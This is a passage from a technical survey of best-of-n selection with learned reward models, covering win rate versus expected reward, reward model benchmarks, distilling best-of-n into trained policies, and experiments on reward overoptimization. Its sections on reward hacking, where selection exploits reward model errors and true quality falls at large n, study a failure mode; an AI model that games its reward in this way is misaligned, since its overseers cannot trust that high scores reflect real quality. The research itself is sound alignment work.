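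Sriraman and Block argue for win rate because developers fit reward models to comparisons between responses and never observe a numerical true reward. It therefore isn't clear that r* has any meaning beyond how it ranks responses. The number of comparisons needed to recover its values with the Bradley-Terry model can grow exponentially with the range of rewards. Evaluations of chat models also usually report win rates.

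Huang and colleagues' examples of true rewards include whether an answer passes a proof checker or unit tests, and agreement with human preferences. They justify using squared error as the most common measure in this literature, but acknowledge that it may not be the tightest, so their bounds may be conservative.

A stronger argument for expected reward applies when some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose 99% of the reference policy's answers have true rewards between 0.99 and 1, and the other 1% are harmful and have a reward of 0. A policy that returns a harmful answer 5% of the time and the best ordinary answer otherwise has a win rate of 95% against the reference policy, but its expected reward is 0.95, below the reference policy's 0.985. In the win rate, a harmful answer counts the same as any other lost comparison. Win rate is a reasonable measure of the style or helpfulness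 of chat answers, but a poor measure of rare, serious harm.

A low pairwise error doesn't guarantee a high expected reward either. Sriraman and Block prove that if rewards are unbounded, the regret in expected reward can be arbitrarily large while both the pairwise error and E_M go to zero. The example with exceptional responses shows a similar problem for rewards between 0 and 1. A reward model that ranked the exceptional 1% last and everything else correctly would have a pairwise error of only 2%, but best-of-n would almost never return a response with a reward above 0.1.

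When every answer is either right or wrong, regret in win rate is exactly half the regret in expected reward, because a policy that answers correctly with probability p has a win rate of ½ + ½·(p − p_ref) against a reference policy that answers correctly with probability p_ref. A small set of right answers now matters to both measures, because every other answer is equally bad. Both papers conclude that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for such tasks, up to a logarithmic factor.

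### How accurate reward models are

*RewardBench*, first released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, gives a reward model a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer, and counts a win if the model scores the chosen one higher. In April 2026, the best of ten results in Wizwand's *Preference Prediction on RewardBench*, a second-hand listing, was 91.8%. All ten came from models with 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

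*RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2026) introduced a harder test with new human-written prompts, on which models score about 20 points lower on average. The highest accuracy in Wizwand's *Preference Prediction on RewardBench 2*, again for 8-billion-parameter models, was 73.9%. Most items have one chosen and three rejected answers, and the reward model has to score the chosen one highest, so guessing gets 25%. A model that fails 26.1% of such items misorders between one and three of the three chosen-rejected pairs in each failed item, so its error per pair is between 8.7% and 26.1%.

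If these were the theory's pairwise errors, the theory would guarantee very little. With an error of 8.2%, the best guarantee for best-of-n is a true win rate of at least 50.4%, at n = 3, while sampling from the top half of responses guarantees at least 58.6%. With an error of 8.7%, best-of-n is not guaranteed to beat a single draw. With M = 100, the original theorem's regret bound falls below one half, the maximum regret of a single draw, only when the error is below about 0.16%.

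Benchmark error is a different quantity from ε_pw, however, and could be higher or lower. The theory defines ε_pw for two responses drawn at random from the same reference policy. *RewardBench* uses pairs chosen to be difficult, in which one answer has a subtle but verifiable fault such as a bug or a wrong fact. Random pairs from one model include easier comparisons, but also many close ones, on which reward models are less accurate. Label noise may also add to the measured error. Benchmarks also use fixed answers, often from models other than the one a developer wants to improve.

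We could know ε_pw exactly and still know little about the responses that selection favours. In the earlier examples, the reward model with independent Gaussian errors misorders 25% of random pairs. The one with rare grading failures misorders only 0.1%, because few pairs include a failed response, and that response is better than its rival about half the time.

| n | True win rate, Gaussian errors | True win rate, rare failures | Guarantee, rare failures |
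|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.835 | 0.934 | 0.925 |
| 100 | 0.920 | 0.943 | 0.890 |
| 1,000 | 0.967 | 0.683 | none |
| 10,000 | 0.986 | 0.500 | none |

The guarantee for the second model is close to the true value at 16 draws and rightly disappears at 1,000. The first model has no guarantee at any n, although best-of-n works well throughout. The worst-case bound assumes that all the errors fall on the responses most likely to be selected, whereas Gaussian errors are spread across all responses. A benchmark can therefore be useful even when its error rate is far too high for the theorems to give a guarantee. Malik and colleagues report that scores on *RewardBench 2* correlate strongly with performance in later use, and best-of-n is one of the uses they test.

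Confirming that an error rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 random pairs with no mistakes, and the labels would have to be at least that reliable. It is easier to measure the win rate directly by asking people to compare best-of-n answers with single draws. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) sets out to estimate this win rate and points out that it is well defined without the Bradley-Terry model. Its version averages over people's actual choices, so a narrow preference counts for less than a unanimous one, whereas in Sriraman and Block's version the better response always wins. About 400 comparisons are enough to estimate the win rate to within five percentage points, but only for the n that the developer tested.

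## Training on selected responses and the guarantees that carry over

Best-of-64 generates 64 answers for each one it returns. Fine-tuning on selected answers moves this computation into training, so the trained model generates only one answer per prompt. The guarantees on win rate and true reward apply to the selection procedure, and they carry over to the trained model only to the extent that it reproduces the procedure's output distribution.

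### What supervised training on selected responses aims at

*RAFT* (2023), short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, repeats rejection-sampling fine-tuning over several rounds. The paper interprets this as learning from a sequence of best-of-K policies. Meta also used rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning for *Llama 2*. It measured the potential gain from a round as the gap between the highest and median scores among a prompt's samples, and found that the best sampling temperature changed as the model changed.

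Let π_n be the best-of-n policy and π the model in training. The supervised loss is the average of −log π(y) over responses y from π_n, and it splits into two parts:

−E[log π(y)] = H(π_n) + KL(π_n ‖ π).

The entropy H(π_n) doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π_n. The best-of-n policy π_n is therefore the only policy that minimizes the expected loss of supervised training on best-of-n outputs. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent π_n.

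Without repeated responses, the remaining gap is measurable, because the density ratio of best-of-n is known:

KL(π_n ‖ π) = log n − (n − 1)/n − E[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)], with y drawn from π_n.

Perfect training should therefore raise the log probability of a fresh best-of-n answer by an average of 0.636 nats for n = 4 and 3.175 nats for n = 64. These gains are small compared with the total loss on an answer. If the reference model's loss is about one nat per token, its loss on a 200-token answer is about 200 nats, and nearly all of that comes from incidental wording unrelated to quality. This may be part of why Gui and colleagues found that supervised training on best-of-8 samples was inefficient and improved only marginally on the reference model.

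Limited data causes a more basic problem. If the training set has only one selected answer per prompt, a model with enough capacity minimises the loss by memorising that single draw from π_n and always giving it. In practice, training has to stop before that point and rely on patterns that many prompts share.

The guarantee that best-of-n's density ratio to the base model is at most n doesn't carry over to the trained model either, because that model can produce responses that never appeared among the draws. If KL(π_n ‖ π) is 0.02 nats for n = 64, the trained model's win rate is within 0.1 of best-of-64's, by Pinsker's inequality, but a harmful answer that the base model gives once in a million times could still make up about 2% of the trained model's responses.

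### Training on answers that pass a check

For right-or-wrong tasks, there is a second justification for supervised training. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that training on correct answers maximises a lower bound on the probability J(π) of answering correctly. The proof writes J as an average of π/π_ref over correct answers from the reference policy and applies the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u. If the reference policy is correct with probability p,

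J(π) ≥ p · (1 + E₊[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]),

where E₊ averages over the reference policy's correct answers. The right-hand side is largest when π is the reference policy restricted to correct answers. That policy is always correct, but for p = 0.1 the bound guarantees only 0.33. A loose bound like this can still have the right maximiser, so the looseness matters mainly when the model can't reach it.

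*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes Qin and Springenberg's remedy, which weights each training answer by π/π_ref. Holding these weights fixed during a step makes the gradient exactly equal to that of J. Clipping the weights to between 0.2 and 1.8, as in the experiments, limits their variance but makes the gradient approximate.

### Distilling best-of-n with two divergences

BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, trains the model to match π_n directly. Its loss is a weighted Jeffreys divergence,

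(1 − γ)·KL(π_n ‖ π) + γ·KL(π ‖ π_n), with γ between 0 and 1.

Both terms are zero only at π = π_n, so best-of-n is the ideal solution for every γ. The first term, the forward KL, is the supervised loss up to a constant. The second, the backward KL, is an average over the model's own responses, and its gradient is an ordinary policy gradient for the log-quantile reward that best-of-n maximises. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) uses only the backward term, which is the case γ = 1.

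The choice of γ matters when the model can't represent best-of-n. Suppose that, in the three-response example, the model can't tell A from B and has to produce them in their reference ratio of 5 to 3. Training towards best-of-4 then gives:

| Policy | A | B | C | Win rate against the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 6% | 35% | 59% | 0.773 |
| Forward KL | 26% | 15% | 59% | 0.695 |
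| Backward KL | 18% | 11% | 72% | 0.760 |

Training with the forward KL gives the model the right share of Cs but leaves too many As. The backward KL penalises responses that best-of-4 rarely gives, so it moves probability from A to C. It also limits rare harmful answers better. With a backward divergence of 0.02 nats from best-of-64, the model can give the once-in-a-million answer at most about 0.6% of the time. But the backward KL can make a model's answers too uniform. In a summarisation experiment with n = 8, Sessa and colleagues found that γ = 0.5 kept both divergences low, while the forward KL alone gave lower reward quantiles.

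Computing the backward term requires the quantile F(y) of each response. BOND estimates it as the share of k reference draws that score no higher than y, with k = 16 in that experiment. Best-of-n raises F to the power n − 1, which magnifies any error in the estimate. Estimating the median response's quantile as 0.6 instead of 0.5 multiplies its estimated density by 3.6 under best-of-8 and by about 97,000 under best-of-64.

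Sessa and colleagues therefore distil best-of-2 repeatedly, each time relative to an anchor policy that slowly follows the model. This practical version, J-BOND, uses only two anchor draws per prompt. A response gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both draws and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is −(1 − F)²·log 16. This equals log F at the median and is close to it at the 10th percentile, but it penalises the very worst responses much too lightly. In theory, the approximation still makes little difference to the result. If the anchor stayed fixed, the ideal policy for this crude reward would beat the anchor 67.6% of the time at a KL divergence of 0.209, compared with 66.7% and 0.193 for best-of-2.

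In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND achieved higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, at each of four penalty strengths. Amini and colleagues report that their method came closest to best-of-n among the trained methods they compared. Neither result follows from the proofs, which don't establish how close training gets to the ideal solution.

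### Learning from the worst sample too

Supervised training on the best response ignores the other n − 1. Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst. Its contrastive loss is the average of

(log[π(best)/π(worst)] − log[π_ref(best)/π_ref(worst)] − c_n)²,

where c_n = (n − 1)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)). The constant comes from the best-of-n formula. Under best-of-n, the difference between the first two terms is (n − 1)·(log F(best) − log F(worst)). Log F averages −1/n for the best of n draws and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst, which gives c_n. It is 1 for n = 2 and about 18.1 for n = 8. BoNBoN adds this loss to the supervised one, with a weight of 0.005 on the supervised part so that the two contribute about equally.

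Gui and colleagues state that best-of-n minimises both the supervised and contrastive parts of the loss, but it minimises only the supervised part. Best-of-n matches c_n on average, but the squared contrastive loss also penalises variation from pair to pair. Best-of-2 has a contrastive loss of 1, the same as the untrained reference policy. The minimiser at n = 2 is the reference policy tilted by exp(2F), with a loss of 1/3. That minimiser is also one of the policies with the best trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, so the mistake does little harm in this case.

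The gap is larger at n = 8, where the loss is about 74 for best-of-8 and about 9 for a policy tilted by exp(22.7F). The tilted policy wins 95.6% of comparisons with the reference policy at a KL divergence of 2.12, while best-of-8 wins 88.9% at a KL divergence of 1.20. Fully minimising the contrastive loss would probably push a model well past best-of-8 in both win rate and KL divergence.

The method worked in Gui and colleagues' experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Training with the contrastive loss alone took less data than training with the supervised loss. But the contrastive loss controls only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so the model could satisfy it by making both less likely, and its answers tended to get longer. Adding the supervised loss corrected this, and the combination got closer to best-of-n than either loss alone. The same reward model ranked the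 training samples and scored the results, so the experiment doesn't test whether the trained model exploits the reward model's errors.

### Other acceptance rules

Developers often keep several responses per prompt or apply other filters. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) covers many such rules with one lemma, in a framework called GRAFT. GRAFT was developed for models that generate images and molecules, but the lemma holds for any generator.

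If we draw M samples from π_ref and the rule accepts a sample y with probability a(y), averaged over the other samples in the batch, then by Bayes' rule the accepted samples have density π_ref(y)·a(y)/E[a(y)]. Training on them therefore aims at the tilted policy that solves the KL-regularised problem with the reshaped reward β·log a(y). If a higher score or rank in the batch never makes acceptance less likely, the reshaped reward never falls as the original reward rises.

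Keeping the top K of M samples accepts y when fewer than K of the other M − 1 outrank it. Without ties, the reshaped reward divided by β is

log Σₖ (M−1 choose k) · F^(M−1−k) · (1 − F)^k, with k running from 0 to K − 1.

This is log F in the pairwise case, where M = 2 and K = 1. For K = 1 in general, it is (M − 1)·log F, the same as for best-of-n, although the paper's text gives M·log F. Exact rejection sampling, which RSO approximates, leaves the reward unchanged up to a constant.

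The formula also helps to choose a batch size. A response from the top K of M beats the reference policy with probability 1 − (K + 1)/(2(M + 1)). Keeping one sample in four gives a win rate of 0.8 with batches of 4 and 0.853 with batches of 16, and the rate approaches the fixed-threshold rule's 0.875 as batches grow. Each training example takes four draws on average, whatever the batch size.

The lemma shows what a proposed rule rewards, but not whether the rule is good, because any policy solves some KL-regularised problem. Anil and colleagues use it to design a rule that counters loss of diversity by keeping only one copy of each correct answer in a batch of M responses. A correct answer with reference probability q then appears in the training set in proportion to 1 − (1 − q)^M. With batches of eight, this reduces the ratio between two correct answers with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05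 from 10:1 to about 3:1.

### When to train and when to select

A developer with a fixed number of examples can train a model on good answers, or train a reward model and use best-of-n. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on a simplified task in which a response is a string of T bits and a target rule determines the correct string bit by bit. The learner has a class of candidate rules with VC dimension d, a measure of complexity equal to the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Supervised training uses m correct strings. Best-of-n uses m strings from a base model, each marked right or wrong, to train a checker. The base model is right with probability at least α on every prompt.

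Supervised training has the better rate when the target rule is in the class and every training string follows it. Its error then shrinks like

d·log T/m,

while the bound for best-of-n is

d·T·log m/(m·log(1/(1 − α)))

if only the last bit counts. A correct string teaches the learner T bits, whereas a mark provides only one. Somerstep and colleagues prove that the factor T can be unavoidable. With fewer than d·T/2 marked strings, there is a case where best-of-n has an error of at least 1/256, with probability at least 1/16, however many responses it draws. If the mark depends on the whole string, the factor T in the upper bound becomes log T.

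Two conditions can reverse the result. The first is that no rule in the class matches the target exactly. Supervised training teaches a rule to continue correct strings, but at deployment the rule has to continue its own. Take the correct string 111, where only the last bit counts, and two candidate rules:

- **Rule G** writes 001 on its own. Given the correct earlier bits, it would predict 0 every time, so it makes three training errors.
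- **Rule H** predicts 0 first and then 1 after each correct beginning, so it makes one training error. Once it has written a 0 itself, it keeps writing 0 and ends with 000.

Supervised training picks H, which always fails, even though G always succeeds. Best-of-n would correctly learn from G that answers should end in 1. Somerstep and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist no matter how much data there is.

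Best-of-n degrades less sharply because it fails only if no draw is correct or the checker misjudges at least one draw. The probabilities of these two events are at most (1 − α)^n and n·κ, respectively, where κ is the checker's error rate on the base model's answers. With α = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, 44 draws give a success rate of at least about 94.6%.

The second reversal occurs when the target rule is in the class but the training strings reach the right final bit in different ways. For a finite class of R rules, in some cases supervised training on fewer than T·log(R)/2 strings has at least a 1/4 probability of producing a model that is right only half the time. The bound for best-of-n depends on log R but not on T. Supervised training eventually learns the target in these cases, but the upper and lower bounds on how fast it does so don't match.

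This theory doesn't directly compare best-of-n with a model distilled from it, because the training strings come from an ideal source rather than from best-of-n. The second reversal is still the closest to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, since a language model usually reaches correct answers in many different ways. The theory also covers only deterministic rules, although real models generate at random.

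### Preference pairs built by best-of-n

Selecting among sampled responses also produces training data for reward models and DPO. A common method pairs the best of n candidates with the worst or with a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies what a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs.

They get an exact answer when the rejected response is a separate, independent draw from the reference policy. With unlimited data, the learned reward is

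log(π_n(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant.

The learned reward ranks responses exactly as the true reward does, but the distances between scores depend on n and the reference policy. For responses that rarely repeat, the learned reward is (n − 1)·log F(y). If the rejected response comes from an independent worst-of-n draw, the learned reward is (n − 1)·log(F(y)/(1 − F(y))), which separates the best responses as strongly as the worst.

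By the first formula, KL-regularised training on that learned reward with coefficient β gives the reference policy tilted by F^((n−1)/β), which is the best-of-n formula with 1 + (n − 1)/β draws. At β = 1, this is exactly best-of-n. With n = 4 and β = 0.1, it is best-of-31. A developer who increases n when building the pairs, without changing β, therefore also tilts the final policy more strongly toward high-reward responses. This follows from the ideal solutions, and Pukdee and colleagues leave the effect on trained policies open.

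In the usual recipes, the chosen response always outranks the rejected one because both come from the same set of candidates. No finite Bradley-Terry reward fits such data perfectly, since widening every gap between chosen and rejected rewards always improves the fit. If the scores are bounded, the learned reward approaches, as n grows, the one that would be learned if the two responses were drawn independently. The bound on the remaining difference shrinks like 1/(n − 1) when the rejected response is picked at random from the other candidates, and exponentially when it is the worst candidate.

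A larger n widens the score gap between the two responses in a pair, which makes the order easier to learn from few pairs, but it also narrows the range of comparisons. If the rejected response is drawn independently, both responses fall below the median in 12.5% of pairs at n = 2, but in fewer than one in 100,000 at n = 16. The reward model then learns the order of below-median responses only indirectly.

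Pukdee and colleagues observed both effects in a synthetic test, where n = 2 overtook larger values once there were enough pairs. On real prompts, 2,048 pairs with n = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with n = 2, though the larger dataset needed half as many generated responses. Finding the best of n responses takes n − 1 comparisons, so the smaller dataset would need 30,720 comparisons and the larger one 8,192. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large n when labels are scarce, partly because they put the number of comparisons at about log₂ n. Their advice holds only if a person can pick the best of 16 with much less effort than 15 separate comparisons.

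### Several rounds of selection and training

Selecting repeatedly with a small n takes fewer draws than selecting once with a large n. If each round of training exactly reproduces the best-of-2 distribution, six rounds match best-of-64 using 12 draws per training example in total instead of 64. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) also reports that iterative training was far more sample-efficient than always sampling from the starting model.

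Training errors can also grow from round to round. If a model is δ away from its target in total variation, its best-of-n policy can be up to n·δ away from the intended one. An error of 0.01 in each of six rounds of best-of-2 could leave the final model as much as 0.63 away from best-of-64. This is a worst case, and errors unrelated to the scores would grow less.

Training on selected responses can lose variety that is hard to recover. A response that makes up 0.1% of the selected distribution has a 37% chance of being missing from a training set of 1,000 answers. A model that only matched the frequencies in its training set would then never produce it. Real models generalise, so they may still produce it, but the guarantee for exact best-of-n no longer applies. To keep the model from forgetting other abilities, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* collects best-of-32 samples along the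 way and trains the starting model on them with additional safeguards.

The reward model also becomes less reliable, because its error was measured on responses from the original policy. Five exact rounds of best-of-10 amount to best-of-100,000, which nearly always fails in the earlier example, where the reward model overrates a flawed answer. A developer could reach that point through modest rounds without ever choosing a large n. After each round, the developer could collect new comparisons on the current model's answers, retrain the reward model, and measure its error on the kind of responses the next round will select from.

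Training offers one protection that selection at deployment lacks. As *RAFT* points out, developers can inspect the selected data before the model learns from it. In the same example, the flawed answer makes up 0.05% of the data in the first round, so reviewers would have to read about 6,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it. By the third round it makes up 4.9%, and 60 answers are enough. Reviewers who check every round could catch it before it dominates the data, provided they can recognise a flawed answer that the reward model rates highly.

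## Experiments: where the theory's predictions hold

The worst-case bounds predict that best-of-n can eventually do harm if the reward model is wrong, but a developer can't use them to work out whether this happens at 50 draws or 50 million for a particular model. Most of the experiments use small open models and mathematics problems, because a program can check the answers, so the true reward is known.

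### Does quality fall when n is large?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the standard demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and used the smaller ones to select answers. As n grew, the gold score of the selected answers rose and then fell. They fitted the gain in gold score with the curve

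d · (a − b·d), where d = √KL(π_n ‖ π_ref),

and a and b depend on the reward model. For small d the gain is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, as it would be for Gaussian scores. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n grows only like log n, the decline is slow. If quality peaked at 64 draws, losing the whole gain would take about 890,000. The fit comes from a synthetic setup, though, and a reward model that learns from another model's labels may make different mistakes from one that learns from people.

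Huang and colleagues instead used questions for which the true reward of an answer is known. They tested about 1,000 grade-school word problems (GSM8K), 512 competition problems (MATH), and about 200 college-level multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry (from MMLU). For each question, they drew about 20,000 responses from a small open model, then simulated best-of-n by resampling from that pool 50 times.

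On GSM8K with OASST, the smallest of the paper's four reward models, accuracy first rose with n and then fell while the learned score kept rising, as the theory of reward hacking predicts. This pattern depended heavily on the reward model, as shown by a count from the paper's published results that covers 11 combinations of task and language model for each reward model, with n fixed at 8,192. The count also includes the paper's pessimistic method, InferenceTimePessimism, which penalises chi-squared divergence.

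| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n less accurate than a single draw | Pessimistic method ahead of best-of-n | Best-of-n ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | 9 of 11 | 10 | 0 (one tie) |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | 0 of 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | 0 of 11 | 4 | 7 |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | 0 of 11 | 4 | 7 |

Five of the nine declines with OASST are larger than two standard errors. The largest was on MATH with Mistral-7B, where best-of-8,192 gave 20% fewer correct answers than single draws. With Llama-RM as the reward model, the same procedure on the same questions gave 133% more correct answers than single draws. This difference between reward models is much larger than any difference between selection rules in these experiments.

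A bound that holds for every possible pattern of errors can't predict which of these outcomes a developer will get. On one GSM8K question that Huang and colleagues examined closely, ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was well below its highest score for a correct one. With enough draws, best-of-n would therefore answer that question correctly every time, even though many of ArmoRM's other scores were inaccurate. Huang and colleagues conclude that their assumptions may sometimes be too pessimistic.

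### Tuned best-of-n and the pessimistic method

The comparison in the table gives the pessimistic method an advantage. Huang and colleagues reported its results at the best β for each task, chosen by the same measure used to judge it, but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Best-of-n still did better in 15 of the 44 comparisons. Its clearest lead was on GSM8K with Mistral-7B and ArmoRM, where it raised accuracy by 64%, compared with 53% for the pessimistic method, a difference well outside the margin of error.

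Huang and colleagues presumably got that result because they didn't try small enough values of β for the better reward models. The pessimistic method becomes best-of-n when β is small enough, so with a full search over β it should never do much worse than best-of-n. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error.

When n is tuned as well, Huang and colleagues find that the two methods perform about equally. They attribute this to the tasks, in which every answer is either right or wrong. In that case, the guarantees on true reward make best-of-n nearly optimal. They suggest grading whole proofs for correctness, where they expect a gap between the methods. Their results therefore agree with the theory but don't test its main claim against best-of-n.

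Two other predictions held fairly well. The pessimistic method's accuracy stayed level or rose with n in almost every case, and the number of responses it went through before accepting one fell as β increased. Accuracy dipped slightly when β was small, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the practical shortcut of returning the best-of-n answer whenever the procedure accepts nothing. Avoiding the decline altogether usually still required tuning β, so the method replaces the problem of choosing n with the similar problem of choosing β, where a poor choice does less harm.

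They also tested open-ended instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini judging the answers. With 128 prompts and five resamplings, the results were too noisy to separate the two methods. This evidence is weakest for open-ended text, where developers most need a learned reward model.

### Soft and adaptive selection

Hsu and colleagues ran a similar test with three of the same kinds of language model and the same four reward models. They drew 4,096 responses per prompt and increased n from 1 to 1,024. They tested ordinary best-of-n along with soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random with exponential weights, and their own method, Best-of-Tails, which adapts the weights to how the top scores are distributed.

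With some reward models, the accuracy of best-of-n again rose and then fell as n increased. Soft best-of-n did the same, as expected at a low temperature, so randomising the choice does not by itself prevent the decline.

Best-of-Tails reached higher true rewards than the pessimistic method and didn't decline as best-of-n did. Hsu and colleagues plot true reward against learned score and describe the improvement over fixed strategies as consistent. The comparison with the pessimistic method is doubtful. That method stops improving early, which they attribute to excessive caution. But the weights they print for it omit the threshold that Huang and colleagues subtract from the score, so lowering λ can't make the rule more selective. If scores average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the printed rule can at most double the probability of any response.

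Huang and colleagues' version has no such limit. In their experiments, it more than doubled Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH with Llama-RM as the reward model, almost matching best-of-n. If Hsu and colleagues ran the formula as printed, the early levelling-off comes from the formula and is not evidence against pessimism.

Hsu and colleagues' case for adapting the setting to each prompt has better support. Across 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of open-ended instructions, the estimated concentration of scores near the maximum varied widely, so a single setting is unlikely to be ideal for all prompts. The estimate uses only about the top √n scores, or eight when n = 64. They warn that it can be very noisy below 50 draws, and many deployed systems would use fewer.

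AlpacaFarm has no answer key, so that part of the study used another reward model to provide the "true" reward. This method, also used by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, can score thousands of answers, but a mistake shared by both reward models would count as an improvement.

### Improving the score with a few labels

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) improves the score itself, whereas the remedies above take the reward model as given. Its method, SLOP ("sharpened logarithmic opinion pool"), scores a candidate by a weighted sum of the log probabilities that several language models assign to it, plus the scores of any reward models. The weights are fitted on a small set of questions with known answers, and soft best-of-n then selects among the n candidates. Weights can be negative, which lets the method use a model that is reliably wrong.

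An experiment on multiple-choice science questions with pictures tested this last feature. The experimenters used an artificial reward model and set how often it favoured the wrong answer. When it was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing on these questions, the fitted weight turned negative and accuracy improved. When they allowed only positive weights, the method ignored the bad reward model and performed about as well as the language model alone, which was right 63.4% of the time when sampled. A modest number of labels is therefore enough to detect a reward model that is bad on the whole. The test doesn't cover a reward model that is usually right but badly wrong on a few rare answers, because 200 labelled questions would probably not include them.

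For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues pooled four small language models on GSM8K. One model generated up to 200 candidates, and all four scored them. The researchers fitted the weights on 200 questions and tested on the other 1,119. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over values of n from 20 to 200. The best-of-n column uses whichever simple likelihood score performed best.

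| Model that generates | Single draw | Best-of-n | SLOP, random choice | SLOP, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

The last column is ordinary best-of-n with the fitted score, and it beats randomised selection with the same score for all four models. Randomising therefore lowered accuracy slightly here, and the gain of up to 3.4 percentage points over the usual best-of-n came from the better score. This fits the theory for a good reward model, where randomising only reduces reward. The results don't show what would happen with a poor reward model.

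The baseline is also a weak test of best-of-n as developers use it, because it scores answers by likelihood instead of with a trained reward model. Choosing among Gemma's answers with the help of all four models also takes more compute than generating a single answer with Phi-3.5-mini, one of those four, but is less accurate (62.8% versus 81.5%).

Wang and colleagues also predicted that if the models' score gaps between right and wrong answers were jointly Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the best weights would be proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, which a developer could compute without any search. When they tested these weights, accuracy for three of the generating models was within about three points of that with fitted weights. For Gemma it was 43.4%, no better than a single draw, apparently because the scores were so strongly correlated that inverting Σ was numerically unstable.

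### What the equilibrium adds

Best-of-Nash selects an answer using the equilibrium of a game among the candidates, instead of choosing the one with the highest score. Hosseini and colleagues tested it on 100 prompts from each of three datasets. An 8-billion-parameter model generated 64 candidates per prompt, and a learned preference model of the same size compared them. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then judged the selected answers against the dataset's reference answers. The appendix adds a comparison with choosing the candidate that has the highest Borda score, which is its average predicted win rate against the other 63.

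| Dataset | Single draw | Highest Borda score | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

The overall gains are large, at 11 to 25 percentage points. The Borda rule achieves almost all of them without any game theory, by using the same preference model and picking the response with the top score. The equilibrium adds about one point on the first two datasets and three on the third. With 100 prompts, a one-point difference means one prompt changed from a loss to a win. Hosseini and colleagues give no error bars, so the results are compatible with either a small benefit from the equilibrium or none.

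The theory predicts a small difference here. In 73.8% of the samples of 64 candidates, the Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner, so both methods return it. Any gain must come from the remaining 26%. If that share is similar in each dataset, overall gains of one and three points mean gains of about four and twelve points on the prompts where the methods can differ. A fair test would use a few thousand prompts and report results separately for the prompts where the two winners differ.

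Hosseini and colleagues also compared Best-of-Nash with ordinary best-of-n. They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same HelpSteer2 data. With 128 candidates, best-of-n with the reward model had a win rate of 64% and Best-of-Nash with the preference model had 68%, compared with 47% for a random candidate. The two methods differ in both the judge and the selection rule, but the Borda results suggest that most of the four-point gain comes from comparing answers in pairs, which may be more accurate than scoring each one alone. Pairwise comparison also requires 8,128 comparisons instead of 128 scores.

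None of these experiments measures the duality gap, which is the quantity the theorem bounds. The duality gap depends on how a policy does against the strongest possible opponent, while the experiments use one fixed reference answer per prompt. A policy could have a small gap and still do poorly against that answer, or have a large gap and do well. The win rate on TLDR increased steadily as the number of candidates went from 1 to 64. Hosseini and colleagues take this as confirmation of their theory, but ordinary best-of-n with a decent reward model would show the same increase.

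### Selection against trained policies

The best-of-n calculations give two predictions to compare with trained models. Best-of-64 should beat a single draw 98.5% of the time, and no policy should have a much higher win rate at the same KL divergence.

People preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to its single answers only 68% of the time, far below the formula's 98.5%. The formula gives how often the reward model scores the best-of-64 answer higher, so the gap combines the reward model's errors with disagreement among people. That disagreement can be large. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed on only 72% of comparisons, so even a perfect selector could not have been expected to reach 98.5% with them.

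The evidence on KL divergence is more favourable. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* found that best-of-n outperformed two reinforcement-learning algorithms and came close to the estimated best trade-off, though it measured this with expected reward rather than win rate. In 2024, Gui and colleagues, and Sessa and colleagues, obtained good trade-offs by training models to imitate best-of-n. In these studies, the reward model that guided selection or training also scored the results. The studies therefore support the mathematics of optimising a given reward, but provide little evidence about whether people would prefer the answers.

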